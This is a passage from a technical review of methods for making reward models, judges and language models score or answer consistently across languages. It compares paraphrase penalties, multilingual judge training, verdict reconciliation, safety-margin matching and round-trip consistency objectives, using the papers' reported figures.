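| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 points | 5.0 → 1.4 points |
| Difficult chat (Chat Hard) | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 points | 6.6 → 6.4 points |
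| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 points | 11.8 → 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 points | 4.9 → 5.5 points |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in both chat categories. But the drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the altered ones, so it also shrinks when a model gets worse on the originals. In difficult chat, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on altered items and fell by 4.2 on the originals. In safety, the drop shrank even though the penalized model was less accurate on both. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety accuracy fell because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety items. But HelpSteer2 also has no explicit coding or arithmetic items, and the penalty still improved accuracy on altered reasoning items.

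The results on paraphrases, the only change used in training, are surprisingly weak. If the paraphrases cover all the items in a category, the penalized model's accuracy on them was about 60% in difficult chat and 79% in reasoning, compared with 64% and 82% for the standard model. It was slightly more accurate than the standard model in chat and safety. Paraphrasing may blur the small differences that decide a difficult item, in which case no training method could fully recover them. These figures are the most relevant for cross-lingual training because a translation is more like a paraphrase than like a typo or a hostile comment.

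Copying the labels to the paraphrases, without the explicit penalty, reduced the drops to 12.2, 12.9, 7.2 and 18.2 points. These reductions were 42% to 59% as large as those from the penalty. Copied labels imply a mild penalty of their own. The explicit penalty was about 40 times as strong, relative to the term that fits the labels, and roughly doubled the benefit. Outside ordinary chat, most of the loss in accuracy on original items also appeared with copied labels, so the loss seems to come from training on paraphrases rather than from the strength of the penalty.

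Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original items partly reflects overfitting and that accuracy on altered items is a better guide to quality. Their downstream tests support this. They used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, then either returned that response or fine-tuned the language model on it. A Llama judge preferred the penalized model's results to the standard model's in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. The same Llama model had written the training paraphrases, so a test with human raters would be more convincing.

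### From paraphrases to translations

The training recipe would work unchanged for translations, because it needs only a scored response and another text with the same meaning. The penalized model also became more robust to changes it had not seen in training. That offers some hope that training with the penalty on a few languages would help in others, but switching to a new language is a much bigger change than adding typos to English text.

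A language offset may account for much of the score gap between a response and its translation, but there is no such offset between two English paraphrases. The offset is the easiest part of the gap to remove, either through training or by subtracting each language's average score afterward, as Zhou and colleagues did. reWordBench mainly measures ranking accuracy, so it can't show whether a penalty would remove an offset. The argument that a penalty would do so is based on the mathematics of the loss.

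A reward model can also score an English paraphrase about as accurately as the original, but it may score a Yoruba translation badly. With a symmetric penalty, English accuracy could therefore fall by more than the 2 to 6 points that Wu and colleagues found. With frozen English scores as the target, only the Yoruba scores would have to change, but to match the target on new responses, the model would have to learn to recognize quality in Yoruba. A few thousand translated responses may not be enough to teach it this for a language that barely appears in the base model's training data.

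### Multilingual training without a penalty

A penalty would be unnecessary if training on many languages closed the gap by itself. Anugraha and colleagues trained their mR3 judges with an ordinary cross-entropy loss to reproduce a larger model's reasoning and verdicts. They kept an item only if the larger model reached the correct verdict with English instructions, with instructions in the item's language, and when it also reasoned in that language. This filter may encourage some agreement, but it did not compare verdicts on translations, because the response being judged stayed in one language.

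The M-Prometheus judges of Pombal and colleagues also had no consistency term. The table shows how often the judges in both studies picked the better response, before and after this training, in English (RewardBench) and averaged over 23 languages (M-RewardBench):

| Judge | English | 23 languages | English minus 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mR3, 4 billion parameters | 88.0% → 89.7% | 84.5% → 87.6% | 3.5 → 2.1 points |
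| mR3, 8 billion | 88.8% → 90.5% | 86.6% → 88.4% | 2.2 → 2.1 points |
| mR3, 14 billion | 89.7% → 90.8% | 88.5% → 89.2% | 1.3 → 1.6 points |
| M-Prometheus, 3 billion | 69.4% → 70.3% | 66.7% → 68.3% | 2.7 → 2.0 points |
| M-Prometheus, 7 billion | 78.2% → 76.8% | 78.0% → 77.5% | 0.2 → −0.7 points |
| M-Prometheus, 14 billion | 82.4% → 79.7% | 80.8% → 79.5% | 1.6 → 0.2 points |

Multilingual training clearly narrowed the gap between English accuracy and the multilingual average for the smallest mR3 judge, but did little for the two larger ones. The largest M-Prometheus judge almost closed the gap, but only by getting worse in English. R3, an earlier family of judges, started from the same base models as mR3 but trained only on English. Its judges were about 2.9 points more accurate in English than on the multilingual average at all three sizes. For the two larger sizes, that gap is wider than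 it was before any judge training. Multilingual data seems to do more to prevent the harm from English-only training than to narrow the gap already present in the base model.

A better multilingual judge may not improve a model equally across languages. Anugraha and colleagues used their largest judge to choose training pairs for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 49.1% to 57.3% in English and from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages. English gained slightly more, though the difference is within the margin of error.

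Pombal and colleagues also tested which kind of multilingual data works best, and their results give reason for caution in consistency training, which usually relies on translations. They added three languages to English judge data, either by machine-translating the English examples or by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new ones directly in each language. On MM-Eval, which consists mostly of text by native speakers, the judge trained only on English scored 64.6%. Adding translations lowered this to 62.8%, while adding directly written examples left it nearly unchanged at 64.8%. On the translated M-RewardBench, the judge trained with translations scored 78.2%, compared with 76.9% for the one trained with directly written examples. Different language models generated the original examples, so translation may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who uses translations for a consistency penalty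 should check its effect on text originally written in each language.

The largest gain on MM-Eval came from a different kind of cross-lingual data, in which the judge grades a translation against its source text. This raised accuracy to 67.5%, mostly because the judge became better at detecting responses that mix languages. That skill is useful, but it doesn't mean the judge gives a response and its translation the same score.

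### Accurate verdicts have to agree

*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) showed high agreement between languages without a term for agreement in its training objective. MrGuard is a guard model, which labels users' prompts as safe or unsafe before they reach a chatbot. The researchers first trained it on 30,000 English prompts and about 6,000 in other languages, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels on increasingly idiomatic prompts. On the parallel test set XSafety, MrGuard's labels in other languages matched its English labels more often than those of competing guards did, especially for unsafe prompts.

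Yang and colleagues point out that they did not explicitly train for consistency, but they copied the English labels to the translations and discarded translations that GPT-4o-mini labeled differently from the original. The training data therefore taught the guard to give both versions the same label, much like the copied-label model in the paraphrase experiment. The competing guards were also trained on different data, mostly in English, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any part of the method.

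High accuracy also guarantees agreement when there are only two possible verdicts and translation does not change the right one. If a judge is right on a share $a_{\text{en}}$ of items in English and $a_{\text{hi}}$ in Hindi, its two verdicts can differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. So

$$\text{agreement} \ge a_{\text{en}} + a_{\text{hi}} - 1.$$

A judge that is right 95% of the time in each of two languages must give the same verdict in both on at least 90% of items. At 70% accuracy, the minimum is only 40%. On XSafety, MrGuard's F1 score (a measure that combines missed unsafe prompts and false alarms) was 94.6 in its training languages, while the best of the other guards scored 83.1. Its higher accuracy alone could explain why its labels agreed more across languages.

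Recent judges fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues had three of them mark answers to knowledge questions in 22 languages as right or wrong. GPT-6.1 almost always repeated its English verdict, which leaves little room for consistency training to help on such questions. Jev repeated its English verdict 93.4% of the time, and a Qwen judge did so 85.7% of the time. Jev's mismatches were mostly in low-resource languages, though it matched its English verdicts on 96.8% of the answers in Albanian, which is also low-resource.

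A developer who needs only right-or-wrong verdicts can therefore achieve much of the consistency they need by making the judge more accurate in each language. But a model that ranks answers accurately in every language can still score the same answer higher in one language than in another, so a developer who applies one score threshold to all languages also has to correct this offset or use a training signal that limits it.

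### Reconciling the verdicts afterward

Some methods combine a judge's verdicts in several languages without changing its weights. The simplest is a majority vote. SEMJ, which Fu and Lu published in June 2026, instead has the judge translate the item and then reconsider its conflicting verdicts.

The table compares these methods on five tests, using a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%:

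| Accuracy | Judge alone | Vote across languages | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

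Voting helped slightly on three tests and was no better than guessing on the other two. Voting works when the individual judgments are mostly right and their mistakes differ. Neither condition is certain to hold for a small model working in languages such as Quechua and Haitian Creole, which are both in XCOPA. If the vote used four languages, as SEMJ did, two-to-two ties may also have lowered its accuracy.

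SEMJ did best on all five tests. It also helped stronger judges, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on story endings from 94.6% to 96.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on cause and effect from 85.5% to 88.6%. The choice of languages made little difference. Accuracy on cause and effect was 63.4% with random languages, 63.2% with low-resource ones and 62.0% with high-resource ones.

The gains in agreement, such as the rise in kappa from 0.22 to 0.39 on Wino-X, are harder to interpret, because some of the other reported kappas don't fit the accuracies. If GPT-4.1 judges 94.6% of story endings correctly on average, then by the bound above its judgments agree between languages at least 89% of the time. When half of the endings it judges are correct, that means a kappa of at least 0.78, but Fu and Lu report 0.29. Either the kappas and accuracies cover different languages or items, or the right answer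 to some items differed between language versions. The improvement in accuracy is therefore better evidence for SEMJ than the improvement in kappa.

### Whether disagreement is worth keeping

Fu and Lu argue that a judge may detect something in one language that it misses in another. If so, a consistency penalty would remove useful information along with the disagreement.

They support this with an oracle analysis, which counts an item as solved if the judge gives the right verdict in at least one of $K$ languages. On XCOPA, the share of solved items rose steadily with $K$ and stayed above the share for $K$ repeated samples in one language.

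This is weak evidence, because the verdicts are binary. Whenever two languages disagree, one of them has to be right, so the oracle counts every disagreement as a success. It fails only on items that the judge gets wrong in every language:

$$\text{oracle accuracy} = 1 - \text{share of items wrong in all } K \text{ languages}.$$

The oracle analysis shows that verdicts vary more between languages than between repeated samples in one language, but it doesn't show whether that variation is useful or random. A judge that flipped a coin in each language would be right in at least one of $K$ languages on $1 - 2^{-K}$ of the items, or 94% with four languages and 99.6% with eight.

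Fu and Lu's data on changed verdicts are more informative. They grouped items by how well the languages agreed at first, then measured how many verdicts changed after one round of reconsideration and how many wrong ones it corrected:

| Initial agreement | Verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| High (above 0.75) | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Medium (0.50 to 0.75) | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Low (0.25 to 0.50) | 17.6% | 13.5% |

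With two possible verdicts, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one. Both columns appear to be shares of all the items in a group. If so, reconsidering raised accuracy by only 0.2 points where the languages agreed, but by 5.7 and 9.5 points where they disagreed. This is surely partly because the judge was wrong more often on the disputed items, which left more mistakes to correct. Even so, the disagreement helped find the items that needed another look.

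SEMJ also beat reconsideration in one language by 0.5 to 4.2 points on the five tests, which suggests that the other languages help. But SEMJ shows the judge four verdicts and four explanations per round, so some of its advantage may come from having more explanations. A better control would sample four explanations in the same language.

When Fu and Lu ran the process for more than three rounds, kappa kept rising while accuracy fell. They call this mild overfitting, in which the pressure to agree suppresses useful disagreement. The effect is small and comes from one method, but it shows that more agreement can come with worse verdicts.

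The objection applies to disagreement about particular items but not to a language offset, because knowing that a reward model scores every Hindi response a point higher doesn't help anyone decide whether a given response is good. SEMJ's yes-or-no verdicts do not separate item-specific disagreement from an offset. For a reward model, a developer could subtract the offset and keep the item-specific differences as a warning that a score is unreliable.

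Fu and Lu suggest also using the disagreements for training, by fine-tuning the judge on the verdicts that SEMJ reaches. The judge would then be trained in every language toward a verdict that took the conflicting explanations into account, instead of toward the average across languages or the English verdict. The trained judge would no longer need several rounds of grading in several languages for each item. However, its verdicts in different languages would probably disagree less often when it makes a mistake, so disagreement would be a weaker warning of error.

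### Judges with an English reference answer

A judge can also compare each response with a good English answer to the same question. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, trained Hercule judges to do this for six languages. A Hercule judge receives a prompt and response in, say, Hindi, and grades the response from 1 to 5. It uses English grading criteria and an English reference answer, which are the same for every language.

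Hercule seems to do better at selecting responses than on the usual benchmarks. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, it judged only 49% of MM-Eval comparisons correctly, although it was trained to grade single responses rather than choose between two. When they used it to select the best of 30 responses in French, Chinese and Hindi, the selected responses had an expected win rate of 64.9% against the language model's original outputs, compared with 66.4% for the M-Prometheus judge of similar size.

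Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, measured what the reference itself contributes. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, sees two solutions to a problem in the target language and picks the one closer in meaning to an English solution. To test it, they took solutions that had reached right and wrong answers and recombined the reasoning of some with the final answers of others:

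| How the two solutions differ | Judge's accuracy with the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One has correct reasoning and a correct answer, the other has neither | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Both answers are correct, only one has correct reasoning | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Both answers are wrong, only one has correct reasoning | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The reference helped the judge most when the final answers were wrong, but made it worse when both answers were right. This may be because valid reasoning can differ from the reference, so a judge that looks for similarity may reject a good solution. The labels are also approximate, because reasoning counted as correct if it had originally led to the right answer.

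Sutawika and colleagues then used the judge's preferences as part of the reward for training a language model in 18 languages. The model trained with the reference-guided judge averaged 64.6% on four tests, compared with 63.5% for a model trained with the same judge without references. It gained 3.2 points on translated competition mathematics and lost 1.0 on general knowledge.

Their reward also avoids the offset problem, with or without a reference. The judge compares each response with seven others to the same prompt, and the share of comparisons it wins is its reward from the judge. These shares average one half in every group, whatever the language. A safety filter can't use them, because a bad response can win most of its comparisons if the others in its group are worse.

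An English reference gives a judge the same standard in every language. Frozen English scores would do much the same in consistency training, but using a reference requires no parallel responses or new loss. These experiments measured whether the judges were accurate or useful, not whether they scored parallel responses the same. The method also needs a good reference for every prompt. That is realistic for mathematics, where one English solution can serve all 18 languages, but much less so for a condolence letter, where a good Japanese answer may be very different from the English one.

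## Training experiments on language models' own preferences and answers

Researchers have tested cross-lingual consistency losses mostly on the language models that write responses, not on separate evaluators. These experiments are relevant to reward models because a language model trained on preferences contains a reward model of its own.

### The implicit reward

In KL-regularized training, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

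$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward. DPO is the Bradley–Terry loss with this term in place of a reward model's score.

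Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and preference training made the good reply about bread dough 20 times as probable and the bad reply half as probable. Their implicit rewards are then 0.30 and −0.07, and the margin is 0.37.

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* uses this reward to carry English preferences into other languages. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO only in English and used it to generate ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts in five languages. They computed each response's implicit reward using the English version of the prompt plus an instruction to answer in the other language. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new training pair.

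To check the scores, they measured how often each way of scoring agreed with GPT-4o on 100 pairs per language:

| Way of scoring | English | Average of Spanish, Russian, German and French |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt | 71% | 65% |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the response's language | 71% | 56% |
| Implicit reward, response translated into English | 71% | 47% |
| Separate reward model, 13 billion parameters | 65% | 62% |

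The three-point difference between the first and last rows is within the margin of error. The pairs also appear to come from the responses that the first method scored highest and lowest, which would favor it. Still, the implicit reward ranked responses about as well as a larger, separate reward model. After two rounds of training, the language model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for response length, rose from 12.3% to 18.2%.

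### Matching safety margins

Zhao and colleagues also began with the implicit reward when they developed MPO, but it failed an early test. They computed the implicit-reward margin between safe and unsafe responses to 100 harmful prompts and compared it with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the margin was larger in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0), even though attacks succeeded 55% of the time in Bengali and 9% in English.

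The average log-probability per token tracked safety much better than the implicit reward did. Its margin was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali, so a typical token of a safe response was 4.9 times as probable as one of an unsafe response in English, but only 1.04 times in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues blame the implicit reward's failure partly on differences in response length and partly on the reference model. Developers rarely release the version of a model from just before preference training, so the researchers had to use an earlier one. MPO therefore matches the model's preference for safe text rather than its implicit reward.

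MPO trains the margin in each language toward the English margin of a frozen copy. Zhao and colleagues applied it to three models in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. For Qwen, they used Chinese as the anchor language because it worked better than English. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful questions that native speakers translated:

| Model | Average before training | After DPO | After MPO | Swahili before | After DPO | After MPO |
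|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 36.0% | 30.3% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 92.4% |

For MPO on LLaMA, the paper reports an average of 5.98%, but its six figures average 5.50%. Qwen's rates in Swahili are very high because it often writes text unrelated to the question, and irrelevant answers count as successful attacks. MPO beat DPO on all three models with the same 700 preference pairs. It barely affected general ability. LLaMA's average score for conversation in seven languages went from 5.17 to 5.25 out of 10.

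Zhao and colleagues also changed the target that the LLaMA margins had to match, and these tests reveal more about why the method works:

| Target for the margin | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% |
| English, frozen | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 17.0% |
| Swahili | 44.5% |
| Bengali | 58.2% |
| The constant 1.58 for every item | 5.1% |
| The constant 0.1 for every item | 56.9% |
| English, computed with the model in training | 64.7% |

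Training with a poor anchor left the model worse than no training. Bengali margins were close to zero, so matching them taught the model to barely distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Even in English, attack success rose from 14.6% to 35.6%.

The constant of 1.58 is the average English margin. It gave slightly lower attack success than MPO but also a slightly lower conversation score (5.17 against 5.25). Zhao and colleagues describe its gains as limited and conclude that matching each item separately is better, but their figures don't support this. Most of MPO's benefit therefore seems to come from pushing the margins to a reasonable size, not from matching them to English item by item.

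The last row is the clearest sign of collapse in any of these experiments. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all the margins may have shrunk toward zero, but they do not report the margins. The damage was much smaller on Gemma, where attack success was 8.0% instead of 6.8%.

### A layer that is already shared

Making hidden states more similar across languages has worked poorly on the same test. Zhao and colleagues tried CLA, which combines a contrastive objective with training to answer across languages, and it left the success rate of attacks on LLaMA almost unchanged at 30.2%. LENS, which pulls one part of the representation together across languages and pushes another part apart, raised the rate to 49.8%.

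In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a layer where the states were already similar. For each layer, they measured how tightly the hidden states of harmful questions clustered by meaning and by language. Early and late layers grouped the questions mainly by language, while middle layers grouped them by meaning. They trained a small classifier on the best middle layer to recognize harmful prompts, then trained the language model to respond using the classifier's output as an extra input.

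Training used only English, Chinese and Korean. Attack success on LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged over ten languages and two sets of harmful prompts, fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. The benefit was largest in languages outside the training data. On MultiJail in Swahili, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56% to 13%, while the other training methods left it between 44% and 57%. The LLaMA average was 8.0% instead of 2.8% when the classifier was on the model's final layer.

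Reward models normally compute their scores from the final layer, where the states are again grouped by language. A score computed from a middle layer might transfer better across languages, but LASA does not test this. Its classifier only has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is much easier than grading the quality of a response. It also did worse when the harm was implicit, as in emoji messages that take several steps to decode.

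Yang and colleagues also retested MPO with these three training languages. On MultiJail, it averaged 5.3% on LLaMA, compared with 6.6% for DPO and 3.4% for KTO, a method that learns from responses labeled good or bad. On Qwen, MPO averaged 8.1% and DPO 8.2%. MPO's large advantage in the original study may therefore depend on training pairs in the weak languages.

### Consistency after a round trip

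MPO needs a safe and an unsafe response. Liu, Qi and colleagues developed direct consistency optimization (DCO) for questions in general. Their definition of consistency compares two ways of answering, for example, a Hindi question. The model can answer it directly in Hindi, or the question can be translated into English, answered by the model in English, and the answer translated back into Hindi. The model is consistent if any given answer has nearly the same probability either way.

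To allow for a difference in confidence, the definition permits raising the round-trip probabilities to some power and rescaling them to add up to 1 before the comparison. This multiplies all the differences between log-probabilities by the same factor. In the earlier notation for scores, the comparison ignores both the stretch $a_\ell$ and the shift $b_\ell$.

If $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the round-trip distribution of the frozen starting model, the full objective has its optimum at

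$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big[\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]^{\beta_\ell}.$$

The weight $\beta_\ell$ sets how strongly language $\ell$ follows the other one. With perfect translation, the result is exactly consistent if the two languages' weights multiply to 1. DCO trains the model's unnormalized log-probabilities $z$ toward this optimum directly, by minimizing

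$$\sum_y \big|\,z(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta_\ell\log\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big|.$$

Both target terms come from the frozen model, so the training is off-policy, meaning it does not need new responses from the model as it changes.

With both weights at 1, the optimum is the product of the two languages' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% in English and 40% in Hindi. The products are 0.36 for the right answer and 0.06 for the wrong one, so both languages move to 86%. But if English starts at 10% and Hindi at 60%, both end up at 14%. In both cases the model becomes consistent across the two languages, but it settles on the answer it held more confidently, whether or not that answer is right.

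Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average entropy of the answer probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain, was 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. The exact optimum would answer 77.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English, its best language.

Liu, Qi and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question-answering benchmarks that together cover 26 languages. They measured consistency with RankC, which compares how a model ranks the candidate answers in different languages. The table shows the changes, in points, after joint training on general-knowledge questions in 12 languages. DPO had access to the correct answers, unlike DCO and CALM. CALM trains the model toward the majority answer across languages.

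| Model | DCO: consistency | DCO: accuracy outside English | DPO: consistency | DPO: accuracy outside English | CALM: consistency | CALM: accuracy outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +10.6 | +9.6 | +12.3 | +13.9 | +4.2 | +4.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | +6.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +3.4 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.7 | +1.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +5.3 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +2.5 | +1.4 | −2.1 |
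| Llama3.1-8B | +9.4 | +7.6 | +10.1 | +8.8 | +3.0 | −5.0 |

DCO also raised English accuracy on all five models, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. Although it uses no labels, it achieved nearly as much consistency as DPO on four of the models and more on the fifth, Aya. But accuracy and consistency do not always rise together. On Aya, DCO added four times as much consistency as DPO but only a fifth as much accuracy. CALM made Llama more consistent but 5 points less accurate.

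After training on only 390 microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B also became about 11 points more consistent in other subjects, and its non-English accuracy on college mathematics rose by 12.4 points.

The experiments with English and Swahili show most clearly what agreement can cost. Liu, Qi and colleagues varied the weights while keeping their product at 1:

| Which language follows | Consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
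|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | | |
| Swahili follows English (weights 10 and 0.1) | 56.6 | Slightly up | +4.2 points |
| Both equally | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| English follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |

The most consistent of the three models was also the least accurate in both languages, so someone choosing by consistency alone would pick the worst one.

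Even the best setting would not give a reward model equal margins across languages. When Swahili follows English with a weight of 10, the differences between log-probabilities at the optimum are ten times as large in Swahili as in English. RankC does not measure this gap because it uses only the order of the answers.

### English answers or pooled answers

In the Swahili experiment, English was the better target by a wide margin. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* makes a closer comparison between an English target and one that pools all languages. The researchers had Qwen2.5 models translate 1,000 English school mathematics questions into other languages and write 32 solutions per language. They then trained the models with GRPO without an answer key. The reward for a solution is $\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the share of solutions in the target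 set that reach the same final answer $y$.

With an English target, a Hindi solution that reaches 18 earns −0.29 if 24 of the 32 English solutions also reach 18. If none of them do, a minimum share of 1% applies and the reward is −4.6. A third version uses only solutions in the same language, so it gives no incentive to agree across languages. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 problems that people translated:

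| Target | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Same language | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| English | 40.4% | 61.0% |
| All languages pooled | 40.9% | 59.6% |

English and pooled targets worked about equally well, and the small differences could be due to chance. The larger model did slightly better with English targets. Before training, its English was at least 18 points ahead of its other languages. The smaller model, whose Spanish was only 4 points behind its English, did slightly better with pooled targets. This fits the idea that an anchor language helps more when it is clearly more accurate than the rest.

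The same-language target shows how much of the gain requires several languages. With it, the small model gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.8 with pooling, and the larger model gained 4.6, compared with about 15. Before training, however, the larger model was less accurate than the small one in Spanish (40.2% against 48.8%) and Russian (37.4% against 46.5%). Something other than mathematical ability, such as the format of its answers, may have lowered these scores, and some of its improvement may come from fixing that.

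A model that answered 0 to every question in every language would earn the highest possible reward under all three targets. Only a competent starting model and a small penalty for drifting from it prevent this collapse.

The English target can also be wrong on individual questions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, measured how much that matters. They had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write 30 English responses to each prompt and chose one as a reference. In each other language, the response closest to the reference became the winner of a DPO pair and the most distant one the loser. They compared three ways of choosing the reference:

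| English reference | Correct on math | Math accuracy | Code accuracy | Win rate on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked against the answer key | 100% | 65.8% | | |
| Most consistent with the other English responses | 90.8% | 65.1% | 47.4% | 42.8% |
| Chosen at random | 81.0% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 39.1% |
| No training | | 58.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |

With random references, the model scored 3 to 4 points lower but still improved on its starting point. These references were right 81% of the time, so this tests a noisy anchor rather than a bad one. The closest evidence on a bad anchor is MPO's Bengali target, which did real harm.

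The measure of closeness mattered more. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues normally compared final answers. When they compared text embeddings instead, accuracy fell to 57.8%, below the untrained model's, even though the references were just as good. Two solutions can be nearly identical in wording but reach different answers. A consistency loss on a reward model's hidden states has the same problem.

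### From language models to separate reward models

A language model lacks the simplest part of the score gap, the language offset. If $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, then for every prompt

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1.$$

Adding a point to every response to a Hindi prompt would multiply the left side by $e^{1/\beta}$, and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. A separate reward model has no such constraint and can score every Hindi response a point too high. So none of these experiments can show whether a consistency penalty removes such an offset. They test whether training can make margins, rankings or answers agree across languages, and whether the model improves as a result.

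These experiments' findings about anchors probably apply to reward models too, since implicit and separate rewards both rank responses. The safest choice seems to be a frozen anchor in the language where the model is most accurate. The size of the benefit is harder to predict. A language model can often recover in Swahili an answer it already gives in English, but a reward model also has to judge Swahili text that another model wrote, including faults that have no English counterpart.

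For any evaluator, the share of matching verdicts has two parts:

$$\text{agreement} = \text{share right in both languages} + \text{share wrong in both}.$$

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two replies in 100 comparisons, and the same reply is better in both English and Hindi. It is right on 80 comparisons in English and 60 in Hindi, including 55 where it is right in both. It is then wrong in both on 15, so its verdicts agree on 70. If training changes the Hindi verdicts to match the English ones, agreement rises to 100 and the model is right on 80 in each language. If training instead changes the English verdicts to match the Hindi ones, agreement also rises to 100, but the model is right on only 60 in each.

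Even the better outcome introduces errors in Hindi. Before training, the model was right only in Hindi on 5 comparisons, and it now gets those wrong in both languages. Comparing accuracy in each language before and after training distinguishes the two outcomes, and counting the comparisons the model gets wrong in both languages shows how many errors have spread.

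## When the parallel data are translations

A consistency penalty needs the same response in two languages, and most developers get it by translating English responses. The penalty then treats each translation as equal in quality to its original. This is wrong if the translator makes the response worse or corrects a mistake in it. It can also be wrong when the translation is accurate but reads like a translation.

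### What each fault teaches the model

In an example from *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025), a machine translated "coward and turncoat" into German as "Feigling und Turncoat", leaving the last word in English. A human editor changed "Turncoat" to "Verräter". Suppose the English text scores 2.0 and the damaged German deserves 1.2. With a frozen English target, the penalty pushes the German score up to 2.0, so the model learns not to mark down German text for stray English words. A symmetric penalty also lowers the English score, and the two meet at 1.6 if nothing else affects them. Either way, the penalty shrinks a real difference in quality just as it would shrink a bias.

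Translation probably does more damage in languages with little data. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares English scenarios with versions translated into other languages and back. The round trip through Zulu preserved noticeably fewer of the original words than the others did, although the meaning stayed fairly close. A penalty with the same weight in every language could therefore teach a model to tolerate more bad writing in Zulu than in German.

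A translator can also correct an error in the original. Suppose a weak reply says to leave bread dough for a minute, and the translator takes this for a slip and writes "एक घंटे" (an hour) in Hindi. The English reply scores 0.5, but the Hindi reply is now correct and deserves 2.0. A score penalty pulls the Hindi score down toward 0.5. If the good English reply in the pair scores 2.0, the English margin is 1.5, and a margin penalty trains the model to score the two Hindi replies 1.5 points apart even though both are correct. The model can only base that gap on accidental differences such as length or word choice. Copying the English preference label to the Hindi pair has the same effect, so the penalty makes an existing problem worse. To catch such corrections, a reader has to compare both versions.

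Translationese is harder to spot because the content is correct. A translator might turn "let the dough rest for an hour" into "आटे को एक घंटे के लिए आराम करने दें", which copies the English idiom. A Hindi cook might instead write "आटे को एक घंटे के लिए ढककर रख दें" (cover the dough and set it aside for an hour). If all the Hindi text in the parallel data is translated, the penalty constrains only the scores of translated Hindi, not those of text originally written in Hindi.

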